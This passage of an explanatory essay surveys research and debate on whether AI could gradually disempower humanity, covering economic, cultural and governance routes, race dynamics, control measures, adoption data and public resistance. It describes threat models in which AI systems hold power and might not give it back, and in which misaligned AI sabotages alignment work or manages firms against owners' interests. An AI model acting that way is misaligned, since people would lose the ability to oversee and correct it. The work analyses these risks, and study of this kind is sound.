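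Other remedies carry similar risks. A government that regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation would also gain power over what they could read. Giving voters more direct control might keep the government in check, but it would make policy more vulnerable to whatever shaped voters' opinions. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence both governments and the public, as tobacco companies did for decades. And if only some countries restricted AI, the most powerful economies might end up as those whose people had the least influence.

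These cases show that a correction can backfire, but not that it has to. The leverage a government gains from paying its citizens depends on how easily it can stop. It can stop a discretionary monthly payment much more easily than an income that is a constitutional right enforced by independent courts. The pessimistic argument is strongest if the economy, culture and the state all deteriorate at about the same time, because then no healthy institution is left to enforce such a right. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because the same incentive, to replace people with something cheaper and more capable, operates in all three.

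### Losing the ability to take over again

People might also become unable to run things themselves, even if they kept the right to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this enfeeblement in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Civilisation has survived only because each generation has learned how it works from the one before. If machines can keep it going, people lose the practical reason to spend years learning how. Russell's concern applies even to machines that serve people well. He thinks the remedy would have to be mainly cultural, with people choosing to value competence and autonomy over comfort.

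Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, developed a mathematical model of a similar process. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who make an effort to learn also add to the shared knowledge. AI agents that give accurate personal advice weaken the incentive to make that effort, so each person benefits while the shared knowledge shrinks. According to MIT's summary, moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, but with very accurate AI the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefits, and there can be a tipping point. The result depends on the assumption that human learning sustains general knowledge. If AI systems could maintain it themselves, society might not become more ignorant, but it would depend on them for what it knew, which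 is closer to Russell's concern.

Some evidence now exists on how individuals hand over their judgment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The lead author worked at Anthropic, and two of the four authors also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. A smaller AI model first screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential harm:

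| Potential harm | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Distorted value judgments | A user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time. This is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who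 always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs up or down. The share rated as having moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of the increase. But different users may have begun giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Complaints about basic mistakes may also have fallen as chatbots made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

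Users approved of the flagged conversations more often than average. They were less positive when a conversation showed signs that they had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often because they regretted a message it had written for them. Where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its chatbot only on immediate approval could therefore encourage dependence without intending to. However, Anthropic also ran a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, using a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the scores did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

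The study measures the potential for harm within single conversations, mostly without knowing what users did next, so it can't show whether people are losing power over companies or governments. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much disempowerment of individuals. People could think clearly and still lose their influence because nobody needed their work. They could also keep the power to vote out their government even if they asked chatbots for advice on every text message.

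Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure power over group decisions directly. Their model, developed for the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

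On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten possible coalitions, all human. If AI systems take two of the seats, there are still ten, but only one is entirely human, so the three people must all agree to win without an AI system's vote. If AI systems take a third seat, they can outvote the people on everything. A minimal coalition has three members in every case, so we couldn't detect the change by measuring size alone.

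In this model, AI can reduce human agency by replacing human decision-makers, joining them as a voting member, or controlling the agenda. In the last case, for example, all five members of a board could still be human, but an AI system would choose which three of fifty possible plans they saw. The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. That coalition could be one human dictator or a group of AI systems, so it matters who is in it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes the version in which AI systems hold power and gives three reasons people might not regain control. The systems might not give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly.

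The model shows how such a loss could be measured but gives no estimate of how far it has gone. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions a system handles. The override rate would be hard to interpret by itself, because it would be low both when the system's advice is excellent and when people have stopped checking it.

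## Would owners, markets and governments keep people in control?

People might still own institutions that no longer need their work. This is Davidson's main reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who claim that people lose economic influence when they lose their wages. If AI does all the work and keeps none of the proceeds, the money that used to go to workers goes to the machines' owners, who are human. Humans as a group would still receive all the income, although many might receive very little.

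Davidson gives two reasons why it needn't matter much if AI systems might come to earn wages. Companies can quickly build more computers to run more AI workers, so competition among those workers could push their pay down to the cost of running them. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give it to people. He also doesn't see why competition would force owners to let AI systems own property, since an owner who wants to keep up with rivals can let an AI run the business without oversight and still keep the profits.

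The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that sharing laws with AI systems matters more than sharing values with them. AI systems would need contracts and secure property to deal with each other, and seizing human assets would undermine the rules they relied on. This gives them a reason to respect human property, but it doesn't guarantee that they would, since the British had their own property law when they confiscated Māori land.

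### What happened to the aristocracy

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren Millidge, 2024) points to landowners who lost their dominance despite having most of the capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years, they had become a minor force in industrial countries, often without any violence. This happened even though factories and railways needed huge investments, which should have made it easy for the existing rich to own them too.

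Millidge thinks this happened partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Landowners understood farms, but the new fortunes came from steelworks and canals. Buying a small share of everything doesn't fully solve this problem, because much of the growth happens in new companies that outsiders can't easily invest in. For example, the economist Philip Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Americans couldn't get a direct stake in the AI company xAI through their retirement accounts, but the sultan of Oman could.

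Owners also can't capture all the value their investments create, since they don't know in advance how much each one will produce. Millidge expects some of that value to leak to AI systems, which would then invest it and grow richer. If 1% of the human share leaked in each round of growth, that share would halve in about 69 rounds, or in about seven if 10% leaked. This would be relative disempowerment, since people could be getting richer the whole time.

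This calculation holds only if AI systems can keep what they earn. The industrialists who overtook the aristocracy could own factories, but an AI system that the law treats as property can't own anything. Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people, or companies giving their systems a little more autonomy each year.

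Taxes could also stop the decline. Suppose that in each round 1% of human wealth still passes to AI systems, but a tax returns 4% of AI-held wealth to people. The human share would then settle at 80%, where the two flows are equal, instead of falling towards zero. So if AI systems gain property rights, a lot depends on whether governments are still willing and able to tax them.

Millidge's best argument applies even if AI systems own nothing. Shareholders already have limited control over their companies, because managers know more, act faster and focus on one company while investors divide their attention among many. AI managers would have an even greater advantage. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar point to the interviewer Robert Wiblin about kings, who began by owning everything and ended up as figureheads.

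But managers knowing more than owners is a problem for owners mainly when the managers want something different. An AI manager that really tried to do what shareholders wanted might serve them better than any human executive does now. The ministers and parliaments that reduced kings to figureheads had interests of their own, so the comparison with kings is more worrying if AI systems are at least slightly misaligned, or if shareholders can't tell whether they are.

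### What does caution cost?

Competition could still make owners give up control they would prefer to keep. David Krueger, another co-author of the paper, offered a simple model in an online discussion. Teams A and B each consist of humans and AI systems, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The humans in A tell their AI to make A as powerful as possible. The humans in B tell theirs to do the same for B, but only if the humans are sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that A will survive but its humans will no longer be in power.

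Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that B gives up almost nothing by staying in charge if its AI is aligned. B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does, as long as it defers to humans about what to do with the resources in the long run and spends a tiny fraction of them on keeping the humans alive. He estimated that feeding everyone currently costs about 1% of world GDP. He also questioned why only one team would survive, and argued that even if only one did, B should win almost half the time.

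Greenblatt then considered what happens if nobody has solved alignment yet. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three months, and B stops for one month to work on safety. B then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the safety work has a 50% chance of success, B wins with its humans still in charge with probability 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of its original chance. He added that the likely failure here would be misaligned AI, which he thought the paper's account of gradual disempowerment didn't describe well.

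The result depends on B delaying for safety only once. With a second month of delay, B would win only if it started more than two months ahead, which would halve its chance of winning, and a third month would reduce that chance to zero. Greenblatt expects one delay to be enough, because once B has AI systems that are trying to stay aligned, they can help align their successors. Krueger expects the burden to continue, because he thinks strong evidence that a system can be trusted will remain extremely expensive, so teams that skip the checking would keep gaining on those that don't.

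Krueger also imagines an aligned AI telling its owners that it can build a successor that will make them win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. He thinks people would often accept. One gamble like this might be reasonable in a desperate race, but after seven in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned would be below 50%. The risk would fall if each generation got better at checking the next, and Davidson expects something like this. He imagines millions of AI systems working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. He thinks a mildly misaligned world would then either improve or turn out to contain systems sabotaging the work. For a similar reason, Shulman doubts that Christiano's slow decline would last.

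Greenblatt has the better argument about what happens after alignment, because an AI can work quickly for its owners without asking them to approve each step. Krueger's concern about checking is more convincing for the period before that, when a developer can't easily tell whether its safety work has succeeded. Checking will be a burden with every new system if it always needs slow human work, but that burden could become small if AI systems that people have good reason to trust can do it.

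Another participant applied the example to companies. One company spends $10,000 a month on a human at $5,000 and five AI workers for the other $5,000, while a second spends the same amount on ten AI workers. Investors will prefer the second. Greenblatt agreed that everyone might soon be out of work, but said people can own a company without working there. The other participant then asked whether countries would face the same pressure, since a country that supported its citizens might lose to one that spent everything on power. Food is cheap, but keeping people as comfortable as they are today would cost roughly the whole of today's GDP. That would become a small expense only after the economy had grown many times over.

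### Control by which people?

Davidson and Greenblatt argue that some humans, though not necessarily most, would stay in control. Greenblatt wrote that the typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring, and Davidson thinks economic forces point strongly towards a concentration of wealth. Davidson accepts that governments might stop caring about citizens whose labour they don't need, but he can't see how this would disempower the people at the top, such as the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of AI companies.

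There may be only dozens of these people, and they would deal with each other repeatedly. If their AI were aligned, they would also have honest advisers to warn them of any coming disaster. In the worst case, Davidson suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of what those systems had won. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is technically solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

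One of the paper's authors disagreed in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, writing that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives wouldn't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. Each country's AI could explain that an arms race was bad for everyone and still advise its government to keep racing.

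Davidson's reply to this relies on there being few decision-makers, because a handful of leaders can strike a deal much more easily than thousands of companies can. Unfortunately, this means his reason for thinking that humans will keep power gets weaker as people share it more evenly. His best attempt at a scenario in which everyone loses power has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI products. In this scenario, people gradually accept that AI systems may use resources for pointless goals of their own. Those who object use AI less, so they control a shrinking share of the economy.

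Concentrated ownership might also be less stable than it looks. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a possible "static society with a locked-in ruling caste", in which the powerful have less incentive to care about other people and slow AI catastrophes become more likely. Trammell thinks that, if automation is complete and nothing else resets fortunes, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts Trammell's reasoning but asks why people would still own the capital or make meaningful decisions in a fully automated world. Trammell's tax would need governments that could enforce it against the world's richest owners, whether human or AI.

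### Slow adoption and many kinds of control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will have time to adapt to AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they had much effect on productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, one company's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

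Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Krueger about one kind of control. If a person has to approve every decision, they write, that person will either approve decisions without really checking them or lose to a less cautious competitor. But there are less demanding options. Companies can audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, limit what it can access, and stop it automatically when something goes wrong. Stock exchanges, for example, adopted new automatic trading halts after a sudden crash in 2010, in which high-speed trading programs seem to have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it, just as many factory workers now supervise machines.

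Such measures would make caution much easier, which supports Greenblatt's side of the argument. They work best when somebody can define a failure in advance. An exchange can halt trading when prices fall by a certain amount, but there is no obvious sign that a ministry has accepted its AI adviser's recommendations so often that it has forgotten how to evaluate them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to lose business if they control their AI poorly. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Where companies can leave others to bear the harm from unsafe products, governments have often stepped in, as they did with meatpacking and aviation. However, Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, where the pressure to match a rival's speed may be strongest. They also doubt that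 AI will ever be much more capable than people using AI, and they say they don't know what comes after the world they describe. Their argument therefore explains why control might last for decades much better than why it would last permanently.

AI has advanced quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in 2025. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and could often do a programmer's full day of work on their own. But Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism didn't depend on slow technical progress. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because AI affects society only when people deploy it. Evidence about adoption is therefore a fairer test of their view.

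Call centers are a good place to look for AI replacing workers, since chatbots can do much of the work. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The latest eight quarterly readings all showed a fall from a year earlier, while none of the previous 62, going back to 2009, did. That looks like a real change of direction, but a slow one. At the same average pace, the workforce would take more than 30 years to halve, although the decline could speed up.

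The jobs haven't disappeared everywhere. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reported that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, though it needed more entry-level openings. Sasha Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also found that overseas call center employment was rising. Worldwide employment can still fall while these places gain jobs, if richer countries are losing more. Hiring has also continued in medicine. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models and has hired 55% more radiologists since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists.

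*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggested in November that AI may be reducing hiring in the United States before it raises unemployment. This would mostly hurt people looking for work, so a low unemployment rate could understate the change.

So far, these figures fit slow adoption better than sudden replacement, but they are much weaker evidence about control. A company could keep all its staff while its AI system made the important decisions, or replace its staff while human directors stayed in charge. Healthy employment in 2026 is also only weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, because in their model wages rise before they collapse.

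### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual scenarios leave out the important fact that people notice what is happening to them and fight back. In Jedlička's reading, the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse. He expects some to have the opposite effect. As AI takes jobs or limits people's freedom, those harmed could organise, vote for restrictions, strike or riot. People might even act before the technology arrives, because they expect it to be dangerous. Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development a "social singularity".

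His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The Luddites had little lasting effect on the machines, but the writers had more leverage because studios still needed their scripts. This suggests that resistance is likely to work best while employers still depend on the people resisting, as Kulveit and colleagues would also predict. Workers might therefore have to secure lasting legal protections before they lose the power to strike.

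Jedlička mainly objects to the idea of a smooth decline that nobody seriously opposes. He doesn't claim that resistance will succeed. He writes that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that people could still lose control permanently. Some groups may also defend AI because their incomes depend on it or because they have become attached to AI companions.

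Events in the United States support that objection. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco in November against five AI developers, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models.

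Neither action had stopped frontier development by early December. The FTC is using its existing powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. It could use them to punish a company for misleading customers, but they don't obviously cover a bank or a ministry that willingly hands its decisions to AI. The lawsuit is more ambitious, but it relies on California's unfair competition laws to achieve something Congress hasn't attempted. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict AI companies, acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the federal government is poor at the ordinary policymaking this requires. When they wrote, it had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing rules, which people on both sides support.

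Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, which would make it less likely that every society loses control in the same way. But a government that restricted AI would also risk putting its own companies behind foreign competitors. If a court in California did halt the five companies, developers in China could carry on, and the American government would come under pressure to let its own companies catch up.
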